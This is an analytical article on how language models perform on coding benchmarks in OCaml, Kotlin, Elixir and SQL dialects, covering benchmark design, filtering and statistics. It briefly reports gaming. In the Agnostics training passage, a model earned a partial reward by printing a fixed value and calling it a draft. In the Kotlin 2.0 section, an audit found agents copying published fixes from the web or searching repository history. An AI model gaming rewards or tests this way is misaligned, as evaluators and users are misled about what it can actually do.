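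Lang and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a measure at the expense of its purpose, but the evidence for that is weak. Most of the OCaml complaints concerned layout, such as redundant parentheses, which a formatter fixes automatically. OCaml also allows mutable variables, which are often the natural choice for contest algorithms. GPT-5 solved 376 problems and GPT-4o solved 261, so GPT-5's correct answers probably include longer solutions to harder problems, which leave more room for complaints. The share of clean code also fell in Java, from 63% to 51%, so the decline isn't specific to functional languages.

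When the researchers asked GPT-5 to correct its work and reminded it to write in a functional style, the share of its correct OCaml solutions that were clean rose from 44% to 87%, and the number of correct solutions rose from 376 to 396. With detailed instructions and feedback from the tools, the figures were 91% and 391. A team that cares about style can get much of it by asking, but a benchmark that only runs tests won't show which models need the reminder.

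### Contest problems in five less common languages

Scores were far lower on contest problems. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, which, like Multi-LCB, draws its problems from LiveCodeBench. It keeps the 499 problems that already use plain text for input and output and leaves out the 381 that need Python starter code. Adding a language takes only a few lines of configuration that specify how to install it and run a program. The models answered with reasoning turned off.

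| Model | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | – | 6% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 22% | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 22% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite 16B | 13% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 11% | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 4B after training in each language | 23% | 22% | 15% | 7% | 15% |

Qwen 3 4B solved 34% of the same problems in Python, 33 points more than in OCaml. The models also ranked differently in OCaml than in other languages. Qwen 3 32B clearly beat the much smaller DeepSeek model in Lua, Julia and R but scored lower than it in OCaml. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the leading coding models of mid-2025, did no better in OCaml than either DeepSeek or Llama.

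These scores don't measure how much OCaml the models know in general. Jaffer and colleagues, who work at the University of Cambridge and build OCaml tools, tested models on the university's first-year exercises, which need no libraries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than Sonnet 4, scored 96.4%. Qwen3-32B scored 62.4% without reasoning and 95.2% with it. The researchers gave the models three attempts at each question, but the gap is probably due mainly to the problems themselves. For a contest problem, a model has to choose an algorithm and write code that reads the input and prints the result in the right format, and in OCaml it can make a type error at each step.

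The setup may have lowered the OCaml scores further. The evaluation software ran programs in utop, an interactive OCaml environment, with two libraries loaded. The models received no instructions about this, so a program that relied on a different library could fail even if it was otherwise correct.

### Raising scores by practice alone

The last row of the table comes from a training method, also called Agnostics, that needs no example solutions in the target language. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a reward for success, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues took 5,369 problems from the contest site Codeforces and had the model write 32 programs for each in, say, OCaml. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. The training software then compared each program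 with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the 32 programs pass, the average score is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The two that pass each get an advantage of about 3.9 and the others about −0.26, so training pushes the model strongly towards the successful programs and slightly away from the failures. If all 32 fail, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

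A model that almost never writes working code in a language therefore has trouble starting to learn it through training. Before training, Qwen 3 4B produced a correct Fortran program in 158 of about 172,000 attempts (0.09%). To make correct programs more likely, the researchers showed some of the model's faulty OCaml and Fortran programs to o3, a stronger model, and asked it for advice on each language. They added this advice, which included a reminder about `+` and `+.` for OCaml, to the training prompts and removed it for the final test.

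They also tried a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. The model learned to earn this reward by printing a fixed value such as "0" and calling the result a draft.

Training in Lua more than doubled the model's Lua score but left its Python score nearly unchanged at 33%, so the model had become better at Lua, not at contest problems in general. In Lua and Julia, practice closed about half of the gap to Python without any new human-written code in either language. Much of the drop-off in those languages must therefore come from what developers do after the initial training on public code. Qwen's developers had probably already given the model this kind of practice in Python.

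The OCaml results support that explanation less strongly. The model's OCaml score rose from 1% to 7%, closing less than a fifth of the gap, while its Fortran score rose from 0% to 15%. Fortran programs consist of loops and assignments, much like simple Python, which may have made it easier for the model to reuse its Python algorithms. The small amount of OCaml in the original training data may also limit how much the model can improve with practice.

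After training, syntax errors in a sample of the model's OCaml programs fell from 55% to 35%, and misuse of built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logical flaws rose from 18% to 25%, as more programs got far enough for such flaws to become visible. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4, which labeled the errors, scored 6% in OCaml itself.

Training on a stronger model's solutions worked less well than practice. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 1,987 Fortran solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning turned on, and it scored only 3%, compared with 15% after practice. Claude scored just 12% in Fortran, so its solutions were poor training data.

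The paper's R results contradict its claim that training in one language doesn't lower performance in others. Qwen 3 4B's R score fell from 10% to 3% after training in Lua, and to 4% after training in Julia. The 8B version also lost a few points in R, though three models from other families did not. Training in any one language may therefore lower performance in others, as NVIDIA's Python-heavy training seems to have done in Kotlin and Rust.

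### Models from 2026

In February 2026, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues still described Ag-LiveCodeBench-X as challenging for leading models, but the newest model in their OCaml results is Claude Sonnet 4. Apart from MultiLangBench, which has models write whole programs, the few public tests of newer models in OCaml are mostly small.

In a small test on 25 February 2026, the developer Benjamin Thomas gave ten models ten puzzle parts to solve in OCaml, taken from Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles. The models worked in a harness, and a single wrong answer ended the run. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Zhipu's GLM-5 solved all ten parts. Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models, was the fastest on every part.

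The other five models, including Kimi K2.5 and two from Alibaba, failed the second part and so never attempted the remaining eight. That part requires counting how often a dial passes zero, which is easy to get slightly wrong in any language. Failing one puzzle in one run is very weak evidence that a model is bad at OCaml.

Thomas later ran the puzzles in twelve languages, which gives some idea of how much the choice of OCaml affected the results. In his summary, OCaml and ReScript, a related language that compiles to JavaScript, came last, which he attributes to unfamiliar tools and idioms. The two larger Claude models made no errors in any of the twelve languages. GPT-5.3-Codex had a perfect run in OCaml but got stuck in Elixir and ReScript and did not finish.

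## Kotlin: JetBrains's benchmark of coding agents

Two benchmarks test coding agents (models working in a harness) on real Kotlin projects instead of contest problems and puzzles. In July 2026, the best agent fixed 86% of a set of issues from public Kotlin projects. In November, the two leading agents solved about 85% of a harder set of public tasks but around half of the tasks from private Kotlin code.

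### What a Kotlin project adds to a Kotlin problem

JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, created Kotlin and still develops it. Programmers use the language for Android apps, backend software (the part of a service that runs on servers) and code shared between platforms. Kotlin has an estimated 8.1 million developers, according to JetBrains' *State of Kotlin 2026* (2026).

Unlike a contest solution, a Kotlin project usually has several modules. A build tool, typically Gradle, compiles them in the right order, using build scripts that list each module's libraries and their versions. If an agent's code uses a library that its module's script doesn't list, it won't compile, even if every line is correct Kotlin. Some projects also generate code during the build, so an agent may search the source files for a class that doesn't exist until Gradle has run.

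Many projects mix Kotlin with older Java code. Kotlin distinguishes a `String`, which always holds text, from a `String?`, which may be null (have no value). If `name` is a `String?`, the compiler rejects `user.name.length` because the name might be missing. Java's ordinary types don't make this distinction, so if `user` comes from a Java class, the compiler normally accepts the same line, and the program crashes when there is no name. To avoid this, an agent also has to read the Java code. Android libraries also change often, so a model that learned from older apps may call functions that no longer exist.

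The compiler can also make an agent's work easier. A blog article, *Why AI Coding Agents with High SWE-bench Scores Still Struggle*, points out that a Python agent may discover a type error only when a test runs the faulty line, while Kotlin's compiler reports it before the program runs. But full Gradle builds are slow, and a failed build can print hundreds of lines that bury the error. According to the article, an agent that works by frequent trial and error in Python would therefore lose a lot of time in Kotlin, but it gives no measurements to support this.

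### The first version, July 2026

JetBrains' blog article *Introducing the Kotlin Benchmark for AI Coding Agents* describes 105 issue-resolution tasks from eight active open-source projects, including the networking library okhttp and the flashcard app Anki-Android. JetBrains built the benchmark on the software behind Multi-SWE-bench, which doesn't cover Kotlin. Each project's tests run in a container, an isolated environment with its own fixed set of tools.

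Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, came first, solving 90 of the 105 tasks (85.7%) with Claude Opus 4.7 at the "xhigh" effort setting. JetBrains's own agent, Junie, using Opus 4.7 at "max", and OpenAI's Codex harness, using GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", each solved 86 (81.9%).

JetBrains has a commercial interest in these results because it develops Kotlin and sells one of the agents it tested. However, its agent did not come first, and the company published all the tasks and the test software, so others can repeat the runs. The drawback is that later models may train on the published tasks.

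Two older JetBrains tests measure knowledge of Kotlin itself, and neither requires a model to get a project to build. Kotlin_HumanEval asks for single functions, like the Python benchmark it is named after, and Kotlin_QA asks questions about Kotlin. For Kotlin_QA, JetBrains (2025) had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 10 against an expert's answer, partly because GPT-4o's ratings were close to those of human graders.

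Firebender, which also makes a coding agent, created an earlier issue-resolution test called Kotlin-bench. Its developers announced on Kotlin Slack, a chat forum, that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had solved 3% of the tasks in spring 2025, about the same as GPT-4o. The difference between that 3% and the 86% on JetBrains's benchmark little more than a year later doesn't measure progress in Kotlin, because the tasks, models and harnesses all differ.

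### How much a lead of four tasks means

If we treat the 105 tasks as a random sample of similar Kotlin issues, the 95% confidence interval for the solve rate is about 78% to 91% with 90 tasks solved and about 73% to 88% with 86 solved. The two intervals mostly overlap.

Because the agents attempted the same tasks, a comparison task by task is more sensitive. Only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed count in this comparison. The best case for Claude Code is that it solved everything Junie solved and four more. If the agents were equally good, each of those four tasks would be as likely to go to one as to the other, and the chance of all four going to the same agent would be

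2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

This is well above the usual threshold of 1/20. Any other overlap between the tasks the two agents solved would make the evidence weaker. For example, if Claude Code alone solved ten tasks and Junie alone solved six, two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. The first results therefore don't show which of the three setups is best.

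The blog article attributes the four-task gap to the harness, since both agents used Opus 4.7. It suggests that Claude Code filters Gradle's output better, but cites no logs from either agent. The effort settings also differed, so the gap may not be due to the harness alone. To separate the two effects, JetBrains would have to run both harnesses at the same setting, and one harness at both settings.

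Another benchmark, *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives cleaner evidence on the effect of harnesses. It tested five models in both SWE-agent and Claude Code, with the same limits on time and steps. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same in each (31.8% and 32.9%), but DeepSeek-V3 scored 16.5% in SWE-agent and only 9.8% in Claude Code.

The harness also changed how the models compared. In SWE-agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 6.5 points higher than Qwen3-Coder-30B (27.2% vs. 20.7%), but in Claude Code the two scored almost the same (21.9% vs. 21.6%). These scores are averages over ten languages, so the effect in Kotlin alone could be larger or smaller.

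### Kotlin compared with Python

The closest comparison between Kotlin and Python is for GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, where it solved 81.9% of the Kotlin tasks. In Vals AI's tests on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are in Python, GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in the same harness and 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent. On these figures, it did about as well in Kotlin as in Python.

That doesn't prove that there is no drop-off. The Kotlin tasks may be easier, and Verified's flawed tests and leaked fixes distort the Python score in opposite directions. The effort settings may have differed too. The interval for the Kotlin score is also wide enough to include both Python scores.

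GPT-5.5, also at "xhigh", scored 29.5% on Senior SWE-Bench, a test from the same month that uses a panel of models to help judge solutions (Ehrenberg, 2026). The model's two scores are more than 50 points apart. The choice of tasks matters so much that a five-point difference between a Kotlin benchmark and a Python one is very weak evidence about the languages.

SWE-Compass, released in November 2025, includes both Kotlin and Python. Its 2,000 tasks cover ten languages and eight types of work, including fixing bugs, adding features, writing tests and answering questions about code. Xu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, tested ten models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2. The models tended to score highest in Java, Kotlin and JavaScript, in the middle in Python, and lower in C, C++, Rust and Go. They scored notably lower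 in TypeScript than in JavaScript.

Kotlin ranks above Python partly because of how Xu and colleagues collected the tasks. They started from existing benchmarks, which contain many difficult Python bug fixes, and bug fixes had some of the lowest scores of any task type. In Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 24.0% on bug fixes and 56.5% on questions about code. The mix of tasks alone can create a gap between languages. For example, a model that scored 25% on bug fixes and 55% on questions in both languages would average 37% in Python if 60% of the tasks there were bug fixes and the rest were questions, but 46% in Kotlin if only 30% were bug fixes.

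Xu and colleagues think the differences between languages depend more on tools than on how hard the code is to write. In Claude Code, the models usually needed fewer steps in Kotlin, Java, JavaScript and C#, and scored as well or better. They attribute this to predictable builds and clear error messages. This fits the argument that Kotlin's compiler helps agents, but early type errors can't be the whole explanation, because plain JavaScript has no compiler that checks types.

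Their analysis of failures also suggests why Kotlin scores hold up. They had Claude Sonnet 4 sort 600 failed runs from each of three models by cause. Gaps in technical knowledge accounted for only 5% to 8% of the failures. In 30% to 34%, the model had misunderstood the requirements or looked for the problem in the wrong place, and in 29% to 42% the fix was incomplete or broke something else. A model can make these last two kinds of mistake in any language. The percentages cover all ten languages, though, and knowledge gaps would probably be more common in a language such as OCaml.

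The way researchers create such benchmarks also hides some of the difficulty of Kotlin projects. Xu and colleagues began with about 50,000 changes to public projects and tried to build each one automatically in a container. About 2% of the builds worked at first, and about 8% worked after 30 annotators had repaired what they could. The remaining changes never became tasks. Projects that are hard to build, where an agent would have the most trouble with Gradle, are therefore mostly missing.

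### Version 2.0, November 2026

JetBrains has since replaced all the tasks. According to JetBrains's *The Kotlin Benchmark*, version 2.0 has 100 tasks of medium to high difficulty, each of which requires changes to several files. Seventy come from 25 public repositories: 30 tasks for Android, 20 for backend software, 10 for libraries and tools, and 10 for Kotlin Multiplatform. The other 30 are backend tasks from JetBrains's private repositories. Each agent attempted every task three times, with a 30-minute limit per attempt.

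For the public tasks in version 2.0, JetBrains also cut off internet access and hid the repository's history. In preliminary runs, it had found that agents could exploit these tasks because their fixes are already online. Cursor, the company behind a popular AI code editor, measured how often this happens by having a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on coding benchmark tasks. In 57% of the runs, Opus had found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had searched the repository's history. The July version of JetBrains's benchmark didn't restrict internet access, so agents may have solved some of its tasks by copying fixes.

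The leaderboard on Kotlin's website, last updated on 20 November, lists 13 setups. All ran at the "high" effort setting except Kimi K3, which ran at "max", the setting its developer recommends. The same label can mean different amounts of reasoning for models from different companies.

| Agent and model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | $0.84 | 9.2 |
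| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 73.7% | $2.64 | 11.4 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 70.7% | $3.13 | 6.2 |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.0% | $0.55 | 6.2 |
| Junie, Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Luna | 69.7% | $0.35 | 9.3 |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Terra | 68.3% | $0.36 | 7.0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | 68.0% | $0.22 | 3.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.7% | $0.08 | 9.2 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K3 | 66.7% | $1.75 | 16.6 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 5.5 | 66.0% | $0.10 | 9.1 |
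| Antigravity, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.7% | $1.68 | 21.3 |
| Antigravity, Gemini 4 Argon | 55.0% | $2.23 | 27.2 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Luna | 54.3% | $0.02 | 3.0 |

The top score is ten points lower than in July because the tasks are harder. Three attempts per task reduce the effect of luck, but with only 100 tasks, the 95% margin around the top score is still five to eight points in each direction, depending on how often a model's three attempts at a task agree. The order of the first eight or so setups is therefore uncertain. Their costs differ far more clearly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs about a tenth as much per task as Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 is not on the list.

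Gemini 4 Argon's low score may have little to do with Kotlin. Its average attempt took 27.2 of the 30 minutes allowed, so many attempts probably ran out of time. It might do much better for a team that can let an agent work for an hour. The table doesn't show whether the model or Google's Antigravity harness is slow, because no other setup uses Argon and none runs another company's model in Antigravity. Junie's entry doesn't isolate the effect of its harness either, because it combines Opus 5.5 with a cheaper model.

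### Public and private Kotlin code

Results differ greatly between the public and private tasks, which the overall scores don't show. *Думали, чем дороже ИИ, тем лучше он пишет код?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives separate results for some setups. The public scores for DeepSeek and Gemini in the table are calculated from their private and overall scores.

| Model | 70 public tasks | 30 private tasks | Difference |
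|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 86.2% | 44.4% | 42 points |
| Opus 5.5 | 84.8% | 53.3% | 31 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.4% | 58.9% | 13 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.8% | 60.0% | 4 points |

The order on the private tasks is the exact reverse of the order on the public ones. A high score on public Kotlin projects may therefore be a poor guide to performance on a company's private Kotlin code, even though the language is the same.

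Some models may have scored lower on the private tasks because they had seen the public projects in training, an explanation JetBrains also considers. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up a fix, but not from reproducing one it saw in training. If the private tasks were just harder, all four models' scores should have dropped by a similar amount, but Gemini's barely dropped.

The two sets also differ in other ways. The private tasks are all backend work, while the largest group of public tasks is for Android, where builds can be slow. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 21 minutes per task on average, so the time limit may have lowered its score more on the public tasks. Agents also had internet access on the private tasks, which would help a model that relies on looking up documentation. Neither difference explains DeepSeek's small loss very well, since it worked about as fast as Opus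 5.5 and both had internet access on the private tasks.

Thirty tasks are also too few to rank the models on private code. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 54 of its 90 private attempts and Fable 5.1 in 40, a difference equivalent to fewer than five tasks. The gap between Fable's 42-point loss and Gemini's 4-point loss is stronger evidence, at more than 2.5 standard errors, but these were the most extreme of the published cases. JetBrains plans to check whether the models reproduced fixes from memory. Outsiders can't repeat the private half of the test because the code has to stay secret for the test to work.

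## AutoCodeBench: why a rare language can score highest

In most of the tests so far, models scored lower in less common languages than in Python. But on AutoCodeBench, which the Chinese company Tencent released in August 2025, they scored far higher in Elixir, a functional language used mostly for web services, than in Python. Because Elixir has only about 0.5% as many public repositories as Python, some Elixir developers concluded from these scores that the language suits AI models unusually well. However, in an experiment in early 2026, five models attempted the same problems in both languages, and four did significantly worse in Elixir. The most likely explanation is that AutoCodeBench's Elixir problems are easier than its Python ones.

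*AutoCodeBench* has 3,920 problems, between 184 and 200 in each of 20 languages. Each requires a short, self-contained piece of code, which a sandbox checks with about ten tests. For 193 of the 198 Elixir problems, or 97.5%, at least one of the models produced a correct solution. The share was 89.5% in Kotlin and 88.3% in Racket, but only 63.3% in Python. The 2026 conference version adds newer models, which raised the Python share to 65.3% and left the Elixir share unchanged. The table shows pass@1 for five of the models in that version, and for GPT-4o from the original version.

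| Model | Python | Java | Kotlin | Racket | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (with reasoning) | 42.3% | 56.4% | 74.5% | 73.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 44.4% | 48.9% | 70.5% | 58.5% | 84.3% |
| o4-mini | 42.3% | 51.6% | 74.0% | 45.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3% | 53.2% | 72.0% | 52.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 33.7% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 37.2% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 12.2% | 4.8% | 16.5% | 7.1% | 35.4% |

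Four of these six models scored higher in Elixir than in any of the other 19 languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did slightly better in Kotlin and C#.

### The case for Elixir

In *Why Elixir is the best language for AI* (2026), José Valim, who created Elixir, offers an explanation based on the language's design. He starts with immutability, which means that a program never changes a value once it exists. In many languages, a call such as `project.updateVersion()` might also change the project's manager, and a programmer has to read the function to find out. In Elixir, the function returns a new project and can't alter the old one or its manager. A model therefore needs to read less of the surrounding code to know what a line does.

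His other two reasons concern training data. Elixir projects can run the examples in their documentation as tests, so the examples that models learn from are more likely to be correct. The language has also stayed on version 1 since 2014, and code from ten years ago still works, so a model is less likely to learn outdated functions. Valim concedes that the benchmark covers only single attempts and that he has no comparable data for coding agents.

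Other Elixir users found the result plausible from experience. In an Elixir Forum discussion started by matreyes, a developer called vkryukov described asking Claude Opus 4.1 for a Bash script, which grew longer and less readable with each attempt. When he asked for the same tool in Elixir, the model got it right the first time. He had a similar experience when he used OpenAI's Codex to write a program in Python and then in Elixir. But both times he had seen what went wrong in the first version before he asked for the Elixir one, and two small tools are very little evidence.

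*Why Elixir Is the Best Language for LLMs* (Davenport, 2026) goes further, arguing that the amount of training data can't explain the result because models have seen far more Python. Davenport, who sells a tool for Elixir developers, adds that base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, also do well in Elixir. The base version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 52% of a set of 50 Elixir problems, compared with 24% of 50 Python ones. This rules out later training as the only cause, but a base model would also score higher if the Elixir problems were easier. Davenport is wrong that Python came last, since PHP, JavaScript, Rust and TypeScript had even lower shares of problems solved by at least one model.

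The scores in other languages don't fit the design explanation well. Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 39.2% in Rust, although Rust projects also run their documentation examples as tests and Rust has kept old code working since 2015. The same model scored 78.4% in C#, its second-best result, even though C# programs change their data freely.

### Original and translated problems

AI models did almost all the work of building AutoCodeBench. DeepSeek-V3 developed pieces of real code from GitHub into complete solutions. It then wrote test inputs, and the sandbox ran the solutions on them to get the expected outputs. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problem descriptions last. In the paper's illustration, the solution is a function that adds two integers. Running it on 1 and 2 gives 3, which becomes a test, and the description then asks for the sum of two numbers.

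This method avoids tests with miscalculated answers, but a description can still leave out something the tests require. Six annotators checked problems in six languages, which didn't include Elixir, and judged 87.6% of them valid. The most common fault was an incomplete description, such as one that didn't name a function the tests call. Python had the lowest share of valid problems, at 83.5%.

AutoCodeBench used its full process for only six languages: Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell. There was too little varied code to start from in the other 14, so for each of them it translated unused problems from one of the six. The table groups the languages by the source of their problems and shows the share of problems that at least one model solved in the original 2025 results. It omits Go (69.1%) because no problems were translated from Go.

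| Source language | Share solved | Languages with problems translated from it |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 63.3% | Elixir 97.5%, Racket 88.3%, Ruby 79.5%, Julia 78.0%, Swift 78.0%, R 74.2% |
| Java | 78.7% | Kotlin 89.5%, C# 88.4%, Dart 78.0%, Scala 77.4% |
| C++ | 74.7% | Rust 61.3% |
| Shell | 70.7% | Perl 64.5% |
| JavaScript | 59.2% | TypeScript 61.3%, PHP 52.8% |

All six languages whose problems came from Python scored higher than Python on AutoCodeBench. They include Racket, Julia and R, which scored much lower than Python when Giagnorio and colleagues set the same problems in every language. On the hard problems in that study, GPT-4o scored 45 points lower in Racket than in Python, but on AutoCodeBench it scored slightly higher in Racket. Both results can hold only if AutoCodeBench's Racket and Python problems differ in difficulty.

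Translation doesn't always produce easier problems, since scores in Rust and Perl were lower than in the languages their problems were translated from. Elixir also scored much higher than the five other languages whose problems came from Python, and that difference can't be due to the source language.

### A filter that is weak in Elixir

*AutoCodeBench* offers another explanation. To remove easy problems, it had a fairly small model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempt each problem ten times, and dropped those the model solved every time. The paper suggests that this model was too weak in less common languages to filter out the easy problems there.

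An invented example shows how this can raise a language's score. Suppose a benchmark starts with the same 100 problems in Python and Elixir, of which 40 are easy and 60 are hard. In both languages, a strong model solves all the easy problems and 20 of the hard ones, so its true score is 60%. The filter model never solves a hard problem ten times in a row. Each of its attempts at an easy problem has a 99% chance of success in Python and an 80% chance in Elixir, so its chance of ten successes in a row is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, in Python and 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, in Elixir.

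| | Python | Elixir |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems that remain | 4 | 36 |
| Hard problems that remain | 60 | 60 |
| Strong model's score | 24 of 64 (38%) | 56 of 96 (58%) |

The filter has created a 20-point gap between two languages in which the strong model is equally good. If the model were worse in Elixir and solved only 16 of the hard problems there, it would still score 54%, well above its Python score.

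The real filter had a large effect where it worked. In a sample of 3,600 problems in the six original languages, it lowered the scores of five models by 18 to 23 points. But it probably explains less than half of the gap between Elixir and Python. Claude Opus 4 scored 80.3% in Elixir and 40.3% in Python, where the filter had removed 25.1% of the problems. If the model could have solved all of those, its unfiltered Python score would be about

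0.251 + 0.749 × 0.403 = 0.55

or 55%. Even if the filter removed nothing in Elixir, it would therefore account for only about 15 of the 40 points. This is a rough estimate, because it ignores the later steps in which another model reviewed the problems and the researchers balanced the topics.

Faulty problems could account for several more points. If Opus 4 failed every invalid Python problem, excluding those problems would raise its score from 40% to about 48%. At most five of the 198 Elixir problems can be impossible, since models solved the other 193.

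The choice of problems to translate may have mattered too. The researchers took them from the pool before filtering, so they could include problems that the filter had rejected in Python for being too easy. A weaker filter in Elixir might then have kept many of them. Some of the remaining gap could also come from a real advantage of the language.

Results from very small models also suggest that the Elixir problems are easy. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 35% of them, nearly three times its share in Python and seven times its share in Java. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters is unlikely to have learned Elixir that much better than two languages with far more public code. Problems it could solve could still pass the filter, because a problem was removed only if a larger model solved it in all ten attempts.

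AutoCodeBench-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers dropped problems with fewer than two correct answers across all the models, then kept those with the fewest correct answers. Only 61 of the 198 Elixir problems remained, and Opus 4's lead in Elixir over Python shrank from 40 points to 9. This selection would remove Elixir problems whether they were easier or Elixir suited the models better, because in either case more models would solve each one. The blog article *AutoCodeBench: When LLMs Generate Code Benchmarks* (2026) nevertheless treats the small number of remaining problems as a secondary sign that difficulty differs between the languages.

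The researchers could settle much of this by running the models on the Python originals of the 198 Elixir problems. If the models scored as high in Python, the problems would be the cause of the high Elixir scores.

### LeetCode problems in four languages

The experiment from early 2026, reported on the technology site HackerNoon, made this kind of comparison with 100 LeetCode problems published between October 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 15 were easy, 59 medium and 26 hard. Five models attempted each problem in Python, Java, Rust and Elixir, and LeetCode's own software judged the answers. Multi-LCB also used the same problems in each language, and it covered more languages, but not Elixir.

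| Model | Python | Java | Rust | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 94% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84% | 93% | 78% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 82% | 77% | 39% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 73% | 65% | 65% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 52% | 51% | 35% |

To decide which differences could be chance, the author calculated the smallest gap that would be statistically significant:

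smallest gap = 1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / N)

Here p is the average share of problems solved in the two languages and N is the number of problems in each. For Python and Elixir, the threshold is about 13.4 points. Every model except Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost more than that, though Sonnet 4.5 did so only narrowly. The article reports no significant difference between Python and Rust for any model, but GPT-5 mini's 13-point loss exceeds its threshold of 12.3.

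Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25 points higher in Elixir than in Python on AutoCodeBench (64.0% vs. 39.3%) and 43 points lower on the LeetCode problems. It ran without reasoning on AutoCodeBench and with it on the LeetCode problems, but that difference is unlikely to cause a swing of 68 points. The choice of problems is a much more plausible cause.

The LeetCode problems may be unfair to Elixir, however, and the immutability that Valim praises may be a handicap in solving them. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), a study of models on a large archive of algorithm problems, found that arrays were the most common topic. A Python program can read or change any element of an array almost instantly. Elixir programs usually use a linked list instead, where reaching the thousandth element means stepping through the 999 before it. A direct translation of a fast Python solution can therefore exceed the time limit,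 which the experiment counted as a failure.

Even in a parallel benchmark, the task isn't identical in every language. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that compilers, standard libraries and testing tools differ, and some of them add failures unrelated to reasoning about the problem. But time limits can't explain most of the losses in Elixir, because Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 83 of the problems within those limits, while Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.

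Contamination is also an unlikely explanation for the newer Gemini model's result. The model came out in December 2025, after some of the problems were public, and its training cutoff is unknown. But Elixir made up only about 0.05% of the published solutions that the author sampled, so the model would have had few to memorize. It could have adapted a memorized Python solution, but then its Python score should have been unusually high too, and GPT-5 mini scored higher in Python.

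For a team choosing a model, changes in the models' ranking matter more than the average drop. GPT-5 mini scored 9 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash Preview in Python but 20 points lower in Elixir. The two Gemini models were 2 points apart in Python and 44 apart in Elixir. Sonnet 4.5's low scores are less informative because it ran without reasoning and with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

### MySQL and Oracle SQL

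The same author also tested the five models on 321 LeetCode database problems in MySQL and Oracle SQL, two versions of the database query language SQL. The two are very similar, but LeetCode has about 15 times as many published solutions in MySQL.

| Model | MySQL | Oracle SQL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.6% | 85.7% | 9.9 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 89.1% | 79.4% | 9.7 points |
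| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 76.3% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 67.9% | 18.7 points |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 80.4% | 66.7% | 13.7 points |

All five differences are well above the threshold of about 6 points. The models rank in the same order in both columns, so a buyer who had only the MySQL scores would still have picked the best of the five models for Oracle.

According to the HackerNoon article, contamination may have affected these results. The problems date from 2015 to 2025, and most appeared before the models' training data ended. There are many more MySQL solutions to memorize, so the gap may overstate the difference in skill. A model could also lose points by writing MySQL syntax where Oracle's differs. The scores alone don't separate the effects of memorization and syntax mix-ups. Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost almost nothing in Elixir but 10 points in Oracle SQL, so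 even a model that does well in one less common language can do worse in another.

### Comparing models within one language

AutoCodeBench can't rank languages, but it can help a team that has already chosen one to compare models. Every model attempted the same 198 Elixir problems, so easy problems raise every model's Elixir score. A user called asianfilm started a forum thread presenting the paper as evidence that models do twice as well in Elixir. Another user, artem, replied that the researchers had set out to compare models, not languages, and also pointed to the weak filter.

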